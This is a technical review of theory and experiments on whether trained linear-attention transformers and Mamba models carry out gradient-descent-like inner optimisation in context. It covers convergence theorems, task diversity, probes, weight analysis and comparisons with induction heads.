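Proving that training produces a gradient step requires finding the weights with the lowest loss (the global minimum), identifying the algorithm they run, and showing that training reaches them. Gradient descent could stop elsewhere, because an attention layer multiplies its trained matrices together, which makes the loss non-convex. Several of the best-known theorems cover only the global minimum. Those that also cover training mostly replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the step size goes to zero, and average the loss over an unlimited supply of tasks.

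### Independent examples

Three papers from 2023 studied a single layer of linear attention on in-context regression. Each prompt has its own random weight vector $w$, a set of examples with independent Gaussian inputs, and a query. The loss is the squared error on the query alone. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* proved that the global minimum is one step of preconditioned gradient descent starting from zero. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) added noise to the targets and found that the optimal step needs no preconditioning when the inputs have identity covariance.

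Their proof also shows why the optimum is a gradient step. The loss equals a constant plus the squared distance between the layer's effective regression weights and the regularised least-squares solution. Lowering the loss therefore moves the layer towards that solution, but one linear layer cannot invert a matrix, and a gradient step is as close as it can get. Mahankali and colleagues found that the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression when the training targets come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, so here the architecture determines the algorithm more than the targets do.

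Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, supplied the missing proof of convergence. If the weights start small and in a particular block pattern, gradient flow reaches the global minimum. For single-number targets and inputs with covariance $\Lambda$, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I,$$

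where $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt and $M$ the number in the test prompt. The bracket is a gradient step from zero, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner. Since $\Gamma$ is part of the trained parameters, it reflects the training distribution and does not adapt to the prompt.

This causes two kinds of error. With identity covariance, $\Gamma^{-1}$ multiplies every prediction by $1/(1+(d+1)/N)$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For $d=5$ and $N=20$ this is about 0.77. The shrinkage is sensible for short, unrepresentative prompts, but the layer applies it to long ones too, so its error falls in proportion to $1/M$ only until it reaches a remainder of order $1/N^2$. The second error arises when the input distribution changes. If test inputs are twice as large as training inputs, the average of $y_ix_i$ is four times as large for the same $w$, and the predictions are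 about four times too large. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix this in the one-layer linear model, although Zhang and colleagues found larger softmax transformers more robust.

The 2023 results are weaker for deeper networks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* describes the global minimum for two layers, but only if most matrix entries are fixed at zero and the rest are symmetric. For more layers, it identifies weights that implement several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, or a version of GD++, where the gradient of the loss is zero or arbitrarily small. Its three-layer experiments agreed with these solutions, but the paper does not prove that training reaches them.

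### Next-token training

In next-token training the examples are not independent, because each token depends on earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that this training also produces a gradient-based learner. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for one linear layer and sequences that follow $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$.

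In this setting, $W$ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with absolute value 1, drawn afresh for each sequence. Each coordinate of the vector therefore rotates at its own speed and never changes size. Each token already contains the current and the previous vector, so the layer does not have to learn token binding. At initialisation, the two weight blocks used in the one-step construction are $aI$ and $bI$, and every other relevant block is zero.

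The theorem also needs a condition on the first vector, $x_1$. Certain expected products of its coordinates must vanish, which they do whenever the coordinates are independent, have mean zero and have finite moments. The condition keeps the gradient of all the other entries at zero throughout training, so only $a$ and $b$ change. They follow gradient flow on

$$\frac{(c_2-c_1ab)^2}{2c_1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the moments of $x_1$ and the sequence length. Training converges to $ab=c_2/c_1$. At position $t$, the trained layer then takes one gradient step from zero, of size $ab/(t-1)$, on the squared error of predicting each past vector from the one before it. This is a learned optimiser in the strict sense, and it has the same form as the hand-written construction.

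But it often predicts badly. If the coordinates of $x_1$ are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then for long training sequences $ab$ tends to the ratio of a coordinate's fourth moment to its sixth, which is $3\sigma^4/(15\sigma^6)=1/(5\sigma^2)$. Because a coordinate keeps its initial size, the prediction for a coordinate that starts at $x$ is approximately the correct value multiplied by $x^2/(5\sigma^2)$ once the prompt is long. This factor is one fifth for a coordinate that starts at $\sigma$ and nine fifths for one that starts at $3\sigma$. Zheng and colleagues prove that its average is one fifth. More context does not help, because every later vector has coordinates of the same sizes as the first. In regression with independent examples, the coordinate sizes vary from one input to the next, and the differences average out.

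For the layer to recover the true process, one step size has to work for every possible starting vector. Zheng and colleagues state this as a moment condition, which requires that the ratio of moments, multiplied by the average of $x_tx_t^*$ over a long context (the star marks the conjugate transpose), map the latest vector to itself. They prove that, given their first condition, this one is necessary and sufficient for recovery. Starting vectors with a single nonzero coordinate of $c$ or $-c$ satisfy it, because the ratio is then $1/c^2$, which cancels the factor of $c^2$ in the average. Starting vectors drawn from Gaussian, gamma or Poisson distributions do not satisfy it.

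Outside the first condition, training generally finds something other than a plain gradient step. Zheng and colleagues studied the case where $x_1$ always consists of ones. If they blocked the gradients of all off-diagonal entries, the layer still learned one gradient step. They proved that without this intervention, the limit cannot be a plain gradient step. In simulations, the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which is a kind of preconditioned descent. The special starting weights seem to matter less. From random Gaussian weights, the simulated layers learned a separate step size for each coordinate and made the same errors on test sequences.

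Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, studied noisier sequences, in which a hidden vector evolves linearly with random disturbances and the layer sees only one noisy number $y_t$ per time step. If each token pairs a reading with the next one, the layer at the global minimum again takes one gradient descent step, starting from zero. It estimates a single coefficient from the products $y_iy_{i+1}$ and multiplies the latest reading by it, so training only has to set the step size. The proof assumes that the distribution of the hidden dynamics is symmetric about zero, and it covers only a loss on the final reading, whereas Zheng and colleagues' loss covers every position. The proof identifies the optimum but doesn't show that training converges to it, though the trained weights in the experiments did match it.

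One past reading gives little information about a hidden state with several dimensions, so Vladarean and colleagues also tried windows of two to four readings. The trained layers' computation then resembled two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which uses earlier search directions to choose the next one, and was no longer ordinary gradient descent. For windows of four, the corresponding directions had cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.93 in two settings, where 1 is perfect alignment. The layers also used a correction that the standard method lacks. Vladarean and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

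### Mamba and the "online gradient descent" label

*Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a recurrent model trained by gradient descent with finite steps from random Gaussian starting weights. The task is regression without noise, and the inputs are independent with identity covariance.

In a full Mamba layer, each token influences how much of its memory the layer keeps, what it writes there and how it reads it. Jiang and colleagues fixed the decay at $a=2^{-1/N}$ per token, so that the memory halves over a prompt of $N$ examples, and trained only the parameters for writing and reading. They justify this by arguing that, on symmetric data, the frozen weights that make the decay depend on the input would go to zero anyway. The resulting model is close to linear attention with a constant decay,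 and the theorem does not cover Mamba's ability to forget selectively.

The theorem also assumes a hidden state whose dimension grows at least as $d^2$ (up to logarithmic factors), a small learning rate and prompts at least proportional to $d$ in length. With high probability, the trained parameters then converge exponentially fast, and the memory $h$, as the query reads it, follows

$$h_l=a\,h_{l-1}+(1-a)\,b\,y_lx_l,$$

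where $b$ is a constant that depends on $N$ and $d$. The final loss, half the expected squared error, is at most $3d(d+1)/(2N)$. A model that always answers zero has a loss of $d/2$, so the bound is informative only if $N$ exceeds $3(d+1)$. In the main experiment, with $d=4$ and $N=50$, it is 0.6, compared with 2 for the model that answers zero.

Jiang and colleagues call this update a variant of online gradient descent. Moving its terms around gives

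$$h_l=h_{l-1}-(1-a)\,(h_{l-1}-b\,y_lx_l),$$

which is a gradient step of size $1-a$ on the loss $\frac12\|h-b\,y_lx_l\|^2$. That loss measures how far the memory is from the vector $b\,y_lx_l$. It does not measure how well the memory predicts $y_l$. Online descent on the prediction error, $\frac12(y_l-h^\top x_l)^2$, would instead give the delta rule,

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+\eta\,(y_l-h_{l-1}^\top x_l)\,x_l.$$

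The two rules behave differently once the weights fit the stored pairs. The weights (3, 4) fit the earlier overlapping pairs exactly. If the first pair, with input (1, 0) and target 3, arrives again, the error is zero and the delta rule changes nothing. With $a=0.9$ and $b=1$, the Mamba update moves the weights towards (3, 0), to (3, 3.6), and the prediction for the second pair drops from the correct 5 to 4.68.

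The trained layer therefore computes a fading average of $y_lx_l$. This works because the expected value of $y_lx_l$ is $w$ when the inputs have identity covariance. The fading has little effect because the oldest example keeps about half the weight of the newest. For $N=50$, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 48 examples. With $d=4$, the trained layer shrinks its predictions to about 0.906 of the true values on average, and the formula of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett gives 0.909 for linear attention. The two architectures have therefore learned nearly the same estimator on this task. Mamba's version is "online" mainly in the sense that it reads the examples in order, not that it corrects errors as it goes.

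Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, propose instead that Mamba-like models act as Bayesian filters, which update an estimate of a hidden state. They show that, for a known linear system, a simplified layer can run the Kalman filter, the optimal method for such systems. Its update does include a prediction error, the difference between the new observation and the filter's prediction. This relies on the transition matrix, which Jiang and colleagues had fixed to a multiple of the identity.

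Zhang and Xing's theorem about trained models assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training reaches a global optimum, so it doesn't establish whether gradient descent reaches one. Their proof that filtering beats gradient descent covers only predictors that treat correlated noise as independent. The transformer in their comparison fits one vector to all past observations regardless of order, whereas the next-token construction uses the order by regressing each vector on its predecessor.

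### How many tasks, and how varied

Most of these theorems assume that training draws a new task for every prompt. If the number of tasks is limited, a layer can reach a low training loss without learning a general method.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, worked out exactly how this happens in linear attention. They fixed the value matrix, which made the prediction linear in the $D(D+1)$ trained weights that affect it, where $D$ is the input dimension. Training the layer is then a linear regression, and each of the $P$ training prompts has a different task and supplies one equation. With $D=10$ there are 110 weights. When they trained on 10 prompts of 100 examples each, the training error fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new tasks fell steadily. As $P$ grows, the main weight matrix comes to resemble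 a multiple of the identity, which is the gradient-step solution.

Without weight decay, and with the less important weights set to zero, training leaves $D^2-P$ directions in weight space unconstrained whenever $P < D^2$. Many weight settings then fit the training prompts perfectly, and the gradient step is only one of them. In this model, the number of tasks needed for a general learner therefore grows with the square of the input dimension.

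Bai and Huang's experiment increases the number of tasks and prompts together, so it cannot separate their effects. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) held the number of prompts at 1.2 million and varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192. More tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. A kernel learner, which uses fixed features, improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks. For a learner that adapts its features, the gap narrowed mainly through improvement on new tasks.

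A network that has memorised its tasks can still adapt to a prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined networks trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. One component summarises the prompt in a "task vector". Even when this vector was large enough to hold all the transition probabilities of a new chain, the network tended to identify which stored chain it was reading and retrieve that chain's probabilities. Linear decoders indicated that the vector encoded how likely each stored chain was. This is in-context learning in the broad sense, but it selects from a fixed list and needs no gradient descent. Whether the component memorised or generalised depended on both its capacity and the number of chains.

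The variety of tasks matters separately from their number. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws the regression vectors $w$ from several low-dimensional subspaces that partly overlap. At the global minimum, linear attention generalises to every vector in the combined span of the subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. For vectors outside the span, its error depends on their angle to the span. The learned gradient step thus includes an assumption about which tasks are possible. For example, if every training vector lies in a horizontal plane, the best layer removes any apparent vertical component as noise.

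Kwon and colleagues also used this model to explain why the training loss often stays flat long before it drops. Under gradient flow from small weights, the layer first learns the directions that the subspaces share, then quickly learns the rest. Training on a mixture of overlapping task families shortened the plateau compared with training on a single family covering the same span.

### From linear to softmax attention

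Commercial language models mostly use softmax attention, for which convergence is harder to prove. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) showed that for some data the difference between softmax and linear attention disappears as prompts get longer.

If the tokens come from a Gaussian distribution, the softmax's exponential weighting produces another Gaussian with the same covariance and a shifted mean, and the shift is proportional to the query. For tokens with mean zero and covariance $C$, an infinitely long prompt therefore gives a query token $z$ the output

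$$W_V\,C\,W_K^\top W_Q\,z.$$

Linear attention divided by the prompt length has the same limit, because the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ over the prompt tends to $C$. For a prompt of $L$ tokens, Boursier and Boyer bound the expected squared distance between softmax attention and its infinite-prompt limit by a multiple of $\ln L/L^{c}$, where $c$ depends on the layer's weights and the spread of the tokens. They prove similar bounds for the gradients.

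Boursier and Boyer combined their gradient bounds with the convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, keeping its special starting weights, to show that softmax attention trained on long enough prompts comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for in-context regression with Gaussian inputs. The theorem does not give the required prompt length, and it bounds the error without proving that the weights converge to the gradient-step solution. It also requires the tokens in a prompt to be independent given the task, which excludes both text and the sequences of Zheng and colleagues. The infinite-prompt limit exists for other well-behaved distributions, but the proof that it is linear depends on the distribution being Gaussian.

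In their experiments, which used five-dimensional inputs and noisy targets, the longer the prompts were, the closer the weights of the softmax and linear layers stayed during training. Linear attention had the lower error at every length they tested, but the gap narrowed as prompt length increased.

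## Small trained models: weights, probes and matched predictions

The convergence theorems assume special starting weights or simplified layers, so we need experiments to find out what ordinary training produces. The best-known experiments are in two papers by von Oswald and colleagues. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* they trained small networks on labelled regression examples, and in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* they trained networks to predict the next vector in a sequence. Both papers compare the trained networks with a hand-written version of gradient descent. The match is closest for a single layer of linear attention, where the weights themselves can be compared, and weakens as the networks gain more layers, softmax and other standard parts.

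### One linear layer

Each prompt in the regression experiments contains ten examples and a query. The inputs have ten coordinates, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the targets follow a linear rule that changes with every prompt. There is no noise, so every task has an exact solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer from small random weights, with 2,048 new prompts at each training step, and scored only its prediction for the query. They compared it with the constructed layer that performs one gradient step from zero, and chose that layer's step size by searching for the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

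The two layers reached the same loss. This rules out exact least squares, which would make no error because ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine the rule completely. The best single gradient step still leaves about half the squared error of a model that always answers zero.

Different rules can have the same average error, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layers prompt by prompt. For fixed examples, a linear layer's prediction is a linear function of the query. Its derivative with respect to the query, which they call the sensitivity, is therefore the whole weight vector the layer has inferred from the examples. Over 10,000 new prompts, the sensitivities of the trained and constructed layers had a cosine similarity of almost 1 and differed little in length, which means the two layers were fitting nearly the same regression model to each prompt.

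Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Doubling the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ while halving $PW_V$ leaves the output unchanged, so they rescaled the matrices to remove this ambiguity. After rescaling, the two sets of matrices looked the same. As a numerical check, they averaged the two sets and ran the resulting layer. It had the same loss as both, whereas averaging two unrelated solutions usually produces a network that performs worse than either.

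The trained layer and gradient descent also lost accuracy in the same way when the test inputs came from a wider range than the training inputs, or from a normal, exponential or Laplace distribution. Larger inputs make the loss steeper, so a step size suited to the training range overshoots. These shared failures are better evidence that the layer performs gradient descent than shared success on the training distribution, where any good regression method does well. Few such methods would overshoot at the same input scale and by the same amount.

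Von Oswald and colleagues also took the layer they had trained for a single application and applied it repeatedly, as if each application were a further step of gradient descent. Both the trained layer and the constructed one soon diverged, because the best step size for a single step is too large for repeated steps. When the researchers multiplied every update by 0.75, both layers lowered the loss steadily over 50 applications, and their loss curves were identical.

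These results all depend on training on enough tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained on small fixed sets of tasks, the smallest containing 128, the layer did not match gradient descent, but with more than about 2,000 tasks the agreement was nearly perfect. This fits Bai and Huang's analysis of training on few tasks.

### Next-token training and a negative control

For the next-token experiments, von Oswald and colleagues generated each sequence by repeatedly multiplying a ten-dimensional vector by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, with a little noise. Each sequence had its own matrix, so a network could not store it in its trained parameters and had to infer it from the sequence. In the first experiments, the tokens already contained the current and previous vectors, as the construction requires.

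A single linear layer again learned to perform one step of gradient descent. Its loss matched that of the constructed step at every position in the sequence, and its weight products had the predicted block pattern. To reproduce the layer's outputs perfectly, von Oswald and colleagues had to include in their theory a learned step size and learned starting weights $\Phi_0$, which are the same for every sequence. This resembles model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a starting point from which a few gradient steps are enough. The matrices also contained faint additional structure, which the paper attributes to a modified inner loss found by training, so even in the simplest case the mesa-objective is not exactly the one the researchers wrote down.

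The layer still matched a gradient step when the matrices made the vectors shrink over time. It stopped matching when every sequence shared the same matrix. One linear layer then predicted far better than a gradient step from very early in the sequence, because it had stored the matrix in its slow weights. The weight products lost most of their clear structure, and a search for the intermediate quantities of a regression algorithm found very little.

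This negative result makes the positive ones more credible, because it shows that the same tests, on the same architecture and loss, can give evidence against an inner optimiser. It also suggests that variation between training sequences causes the optimiser to form. Ordinary text contains both facts that hold across documents and patterns that hold only within one, so these experiments do not settle which of the two kinds of solution training on text is more likely to produce.

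Mahankali and colleagues, among others, proved that a gradient step is the best that one linear layer can do on this kind of regression. Training that reaches the lowest loss must therefore produce a gradient step, and the experiments confirm that ordinary training does. These one-layer experiments cannot show whether training tends to produce gradient descent rather than other learning algorithms, because one linear layer cannot implement a better one.

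### Deeper linear networks and the objection to GD++

With more than one layer, the trained networks no longer match plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped network that applies the same layer twice, and a five-layer network in which each layer has its own weights. Both achieved a lower loss than the same number of gradient steps with tuned step sizes. Early in training, their sensitivities became more similar to those of gradient descent, but the similarity levelled off below 1, and in the looped network it declined as the network's loss fell below that of plain descent. GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer, matched both networks almost perfectly.

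One can object that this fits the algorithm to the network. The hypothesis was gradient descent, and when the networks turned out to be doing something else, the paper introduced a non-standard algorithm with an adjustable parameter $\gamma$. For the five-layer network, each layer has its own step size and $\gamma$, which makes ten adjustable numbers. With that many, one might find a matching variant of gradient descent for many networks that improve their predictions layer by layer. The theorem of Vladymyrov and colleagues strengthens the objection, because it describes every linear transformer as a kind of preconditioned descent, whatever its weights.

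How serious this is depends on how the step sizes and $\gamma$ were chosen. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned them for low loss on the regression tasks, using the same training set-up as for the networks, and not to imitate the trained networks. They did, however, choose the form of the algorithm after plain gradient descent had failed. For the looped network, $\gamma$ can also be read directly from the trained weights. The paper gives its values for networks trained with different numbers of examples per prompt, along with the range of curvatures in those tasks. Putting both into the curvature formula for GD++ shows how much the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature changes.

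| Examples per prompt | Range of curvatures | $\gamma$ in the trained weights | Ratio before | Ratio after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.097 to 7.7 | 0.099 | 80 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 10.8 | 0.056 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 to 17.2 | 0.029 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

In each case, the trained $\gamma$ lowers the ratio several-fold and stays below the values that would erase a direction from the data. The trained values are also close to those the paper's analysis gives as best, though slightly smaller. There would be no reason to expect this if $\gamma$ served only to improve a fit.

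The algebra also explains why a single-layer model shows plain gradient descent. Transformed inputs affect the prediction only through later layers, so transforming them can't improve the prediction of a model with one layer.

The evidence for the five-layer network is weaker. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss for most random seeds. One layer can undo a change of scale in another, and the simple correction that worked for a single layer does not handle this. The network's predictions also matched the algorithm's less closely far from the training range. The comparison is less informative there anyway, because von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable, which stops the losses of both the network and the algorithm from growing.

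Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, later found an algorithm that needs no fitted constants. They trained a network of linear attention layers on millions of matrices, each with one block hidden. The hidden block could be a single number to predict or part of a large table of similarities to fill in from the visible part. The matrices were low-rank, meaning a few underlying patterns generate all the entries, so the visible blocks carry information about the hidden one. The training set-up gave the network no indication that the tasks were related.

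Lutz and colleagues then multiplied out the trained layers algebraically. They found the same update rule, with no free parameters, when the network could see all the data, when attention could only make updates of limited rank, and when the data were split up as in distributed computing. They proved that with all the data available, the rule has second-order convergence, like Newton's method. This supports the main claim about deep linear networks, that training finds an iterative solver that converges faster than plain gradient descent. Because the evidence comes from the weights, it does not depend on choosing an algorithm to match a loss curve.

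### Six layers and sixteen numbers per head

The next-token paper responds to the objection about GD++ by testing an algorithm derived from the construction in which early layers approximate the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$ and a later layer takes one gradient step. The early layers use Chebyshev iteration, an established numerical method. Most of the algorithm consists of transforming the inputs, a step that had looked like an afterthought in GD++.

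Von Oswald and colleagues examined the weights of a six-layer linear network. Each layer had four attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own matrices. Each head's two weight products contain 3,200 numbers in total. After training, these numbers formed square blocks, many of them close to a multiple of the identity matrix. They replaced each such block with its average diagonal value times the identity and set the rest to zero, which left 16 numbers per head. The compressed network performed almost exactly like the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two.

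A multiple of the identity treats all ten coordinates alike, so the compressed network has no place to store facts about particular sequences. The trained network therefore implements a general procedure with very few settings. But the 16 numbers were taken from the trained network, so the agreement does not confirm a prediction made in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues also could not reduce the compressed formula, which they call "convoluted", to the algorithm they had derived.

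They therefore used probes, fitting a linear decoder at each layer and position to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. One set of decoders predicted the next vector in the sequence, to test whether the prediction improves from layer to layer. The other predicted the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer sequences.

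Decoding the next vector is weak evidence for descent, because it would work in any network that builds up its prediction gradually. The preconditioned input is a more specific target. The same decoder is used for sequences with different matrices $A_t$, so it cannot do the inversion on its own. If it decodes the preconditioned input more accurately after each layer, the layers must be doing roughly that inversion. When all sequences shared one matrix, the same probe was less accurate and hardly improved with depth.

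A network with $k$ layers and $k$ steps of the derived algorithm also had almost the same prediction error at every sequence length. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's constants to minimise its prediction error, not to make it resemble the network. The theory can therefore be used to predict how well a network of a given depth will do without examining the network. GD++, with ten numbers chosen layer by layer, did this less convincingly.

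Still, this compares average errors, not predictions on individual sequences. If the trained model and the derived algorithm are both nearly the best that $k$ layers can do, their errors will be similar even if they work differently inside. The next-token results therefore answer the objection that the algorithm was invented to fit the findings, but they don't show a weight-by-weight match like the one for the single layer.

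### Token binding and the softmax

Standard transformers add the softmax, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. They also receive one vector per token, so they need token binding before they can run a regression on successive vectors.

Several measurements indicate that trained networks do this in their first layer. In a seven-layer transformer trained on the rotating sequences, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the first layer's attention weights over 2,048 sequences. Nearly all the attention went to the current token and the one before it, whatever the tokens contained. After that layer, a linear decoder at position 50 could recover vector 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older vectors. The derivative of the layer's output with respect to each input token showed the same pattern.

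Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on regression prompts in which inputs and targets came as separate tokens. Its loss stayed high for a long time, then fell abruptly to that of one gradient step, even though the network had two layers. Shortly before the fall, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token and no other. This is what one would expect if the first layer binds each input to its target, leaving only the second to learn from the pairs.

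They could not get this network to train with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax attention there. Softmax attention can put nearly all of its weight on one token, so it copies cleanly, while linear attention mixes all the tokens so far. In the next-token experiments, networks made entirely of Mesa layers also bound neighbouring tokens less clearly than networks that began with a softmax layer. Linear recurrent models may therefore depend on their short convolutions to bind tokens.

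The softmax is less helpful for the gradient step itself. On regression, a single softmax head did not match one step of gradient descent at any learning rate or initialisation that von Oswald and colleagues tried. Two heads came much closer because the off-diagonal parts of their matrices had almost the same size and opposite signs, so they cancelled in the sum and left the nearly diagonal matrix that the construction requires. The two-head layer's sensitivities were close to those of gradient descent, but a linear layer's matched them more exactly.

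Layer normalisation also lowered both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent. But when test inputs were much larger than those in training, the normalised network did better than gradient descent, probably because rescaling keeps large inputs from causing an overshoot. It is therefore following a different rule, at least in that range, unlike the linear layer, which reproduced gradient descent's failures on such inputs.

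Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether the softmax in full transformers matters after the first layer. They recorded the inputs and outputs of one softmax layer in a trained network, trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs, and swapped it in. They repeated this for every layer, with vectors of 4 to 60 dimensions and sequences four times as long as the dimension. As the dimension grew, the loss with a linear replacement approached the original network's loss for every layer except the first, which stayed strongly nonlinear. The replacement layers' weights also looked much like the original ones.

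The later layers of these softmax networks thus behave like linear attention on the data they were trained on, so results about linear attention are relevant to them. The replacement test does not show which algorithm those layers run, because a linear layer can run many different algorithms and the one in this test learned its weights by copying the original layer.

### Least squares and induction heads

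Induction heads, a rival explanation of in-context learning, also begin with token binding. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that continues a repeated pattern. The first layer binds tokens together. The second finds earlier places in the text that resemble the current token and copies what came next, so it can complete a repeated "Hakuna Matata". Earlier interpretability work, which von Oswald and colleagues cite, found that the appearance of this mechanism during language model training correlates strongly with improvements in in-context learning.

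For continuous vectors, the second layer predicts a weighted average of past successors:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_{i+1}\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,s_i^\top s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\exp(\beta\,s_j^\top s_t)}.$$

With a large $\beta$, nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and the prediction is the vector that followed it. Least squares uses the same pairs of neighbouring vectors but fits one matrix to all of them, then applies that matrix to the current vector. The induction head needs a highly nonlinear softmax, while the regression algorithm needs nearly linear attention.

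Matching only works well if some past vector is close to the current one, which becomes less likely as the dimension grows. Among 16 random directions in 4 dimensions, the best match to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Among 240 random directions in 60 dimensions, it is only about 0.35, so what followed the best match is a poor guide to what comes next. Least squares does not need a close match, because it uses every pair to estimate the matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues cite results for ordinary regression in which the error of well-regularised least squares does not depend on the dimension, provided the number of examples grows in proportion to it. The error of matching methods generally rises exponentially with the dimension.

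They compared the matching method, using the best $\beta$ for each dimension, with least squares, using the best regulariser. Least squares always predicted better and was barely affected by the dimension, while the matching method got steadily worse as the dimension grew. Together with the finding that the later layers are nearly linear, this makes induction heads an unlikely explanation for how these networks handle high-dimensional sequences.

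The result depends heavily on the task. One matrix completely explains the data from a linear system, so fitting a matrix is the right method, and noisy rotations rarely return to the same point, so exact matches are rare. Text contains many exact repetitions, such as names and quotations, for which a good match gives the right answer. The experiment separates two mechanisms that share a first layer, but it provides little evidence about which one a language model would use for a given prompt.

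### Hidden states and nonlinear dynamics

A regression on raw vectors is enough only when each vector contains everything needed to predict the next one. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences that don't meet this condition. In one version, a hidden vector of 15 coordinates evolves linearly, and the network receives only 5 numbers at each step.

Least squares can still solve this problem if it works with several observations at once. Three consecutive observations contain 15 numbers, which without noise are generally enough to determine the hidden state. The stack of the last three observations then evolves by a fixed matrix, which the network can estimate from the sequence. With noise, further observations help average out the errors. The theory therefore predicts that the first layer will gather more than one past token, and it did. At position 50, a linear decoder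 could recover vectors 46 to 49 with low error. Networks with more room in their token vectors copied more of the past.

In the nonlinear version, a fixed neural network transforms the hidden vector before the matrix acts on it. Only the matrix changes from one sequence to the next, so a transformer can learn the transformation in its slow weights and the matrix in context. Linear decoders recovered the transformed vectors from the early feed-forward layers more accurately as training went on, which suggests that the network had learned suitable features.

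Von Oswald and colleagues then gave their derived algorithm the correct features, which were the true transformation in the nonlinear task and a well-chosen stack of observations in the other. Seven steps of the algorithm produced error curves close to those of a seven-layer transformer, so the transformer predicts about as well as a regression given the right representation. This is the loosest of the matches, because the researchers supplied the part of the solution that the network had to learn.

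An earlier experiment with sine waves gave a similar result. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a feed-forward network followed by one linear attention layer to fit a wave of unknown height and phase from ten points. They compared it with a feed-forward network whose last layer takes an actual gradient step. Both started from the same random weights. After training, the two models predicted similar curves before seeing any points from a wave and adjusted them in similar ways afterwards, although their derivatives did not match exactly.

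### From probes to causal tests

A probe cannot show whether the network uses the quantity it detects or only computes it as a by-product. In these experiments, this uncertainty is greatest for the softmax networks, where the evidence for an inner optimiser is mainly probes and matching error curves. In a purely linear network, researchers can multiply out the weights, as Lutz and colleagues did, and see what each layer contributes.

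The usual causal test is activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and check how the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that probing finds only correlations, whereas patching allows definitive causal claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious, because the copied activation may not fit its new surroundings and can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Several circuits may also do the same job, so that changing one has little effect, or the patch may change a correlated quantity along with the intended one. The book recommends combining patches with other interventions, including control patches of unrelated activations.

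Under the regression hypothesis, the model follows the derived algorithm, whose output is a matrix built from the past, $\sum_i s_{i+1}s_i^\top$, times the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$. In such a test, replacing only the preconditioned input with that of another sequence should therefore give the old matrix times the new vector, in every coordinate. If the output hardly changed, or changed in some other direction, that would count against the hypothesis even if the probes had succeeded. The interventions of von Oswald and colleagues are coarser, since they replace or repeat whole layers.

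For linear recurrent models other than linear attention, there is little weight-level evidence of this kind. The clearest result for Mamba is still the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which covers a simplified layer. They also mention experiments in which transformers learned an in-context recall task with vector-valued items that Mamba could not learn, while Mamba learned sparse parity in context and transformers failed to. In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a few unknown positions is odd or even. Given these differences, a trained Mamba may not work by gradient descent even if a transformer's weights match it.

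DeltaNet's update is a gradient step by design. *OSDN* (2026), which adds preconditioning to DeltaNet, also derives the update this way. Finding such a step inside a trained DeltaNet would therefore not show that the model learned it, so a weight-level study would have to examine the learned keys and values instead.

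## Layers designed to optimise: DeltaNet, test-time training and the Mesa layer

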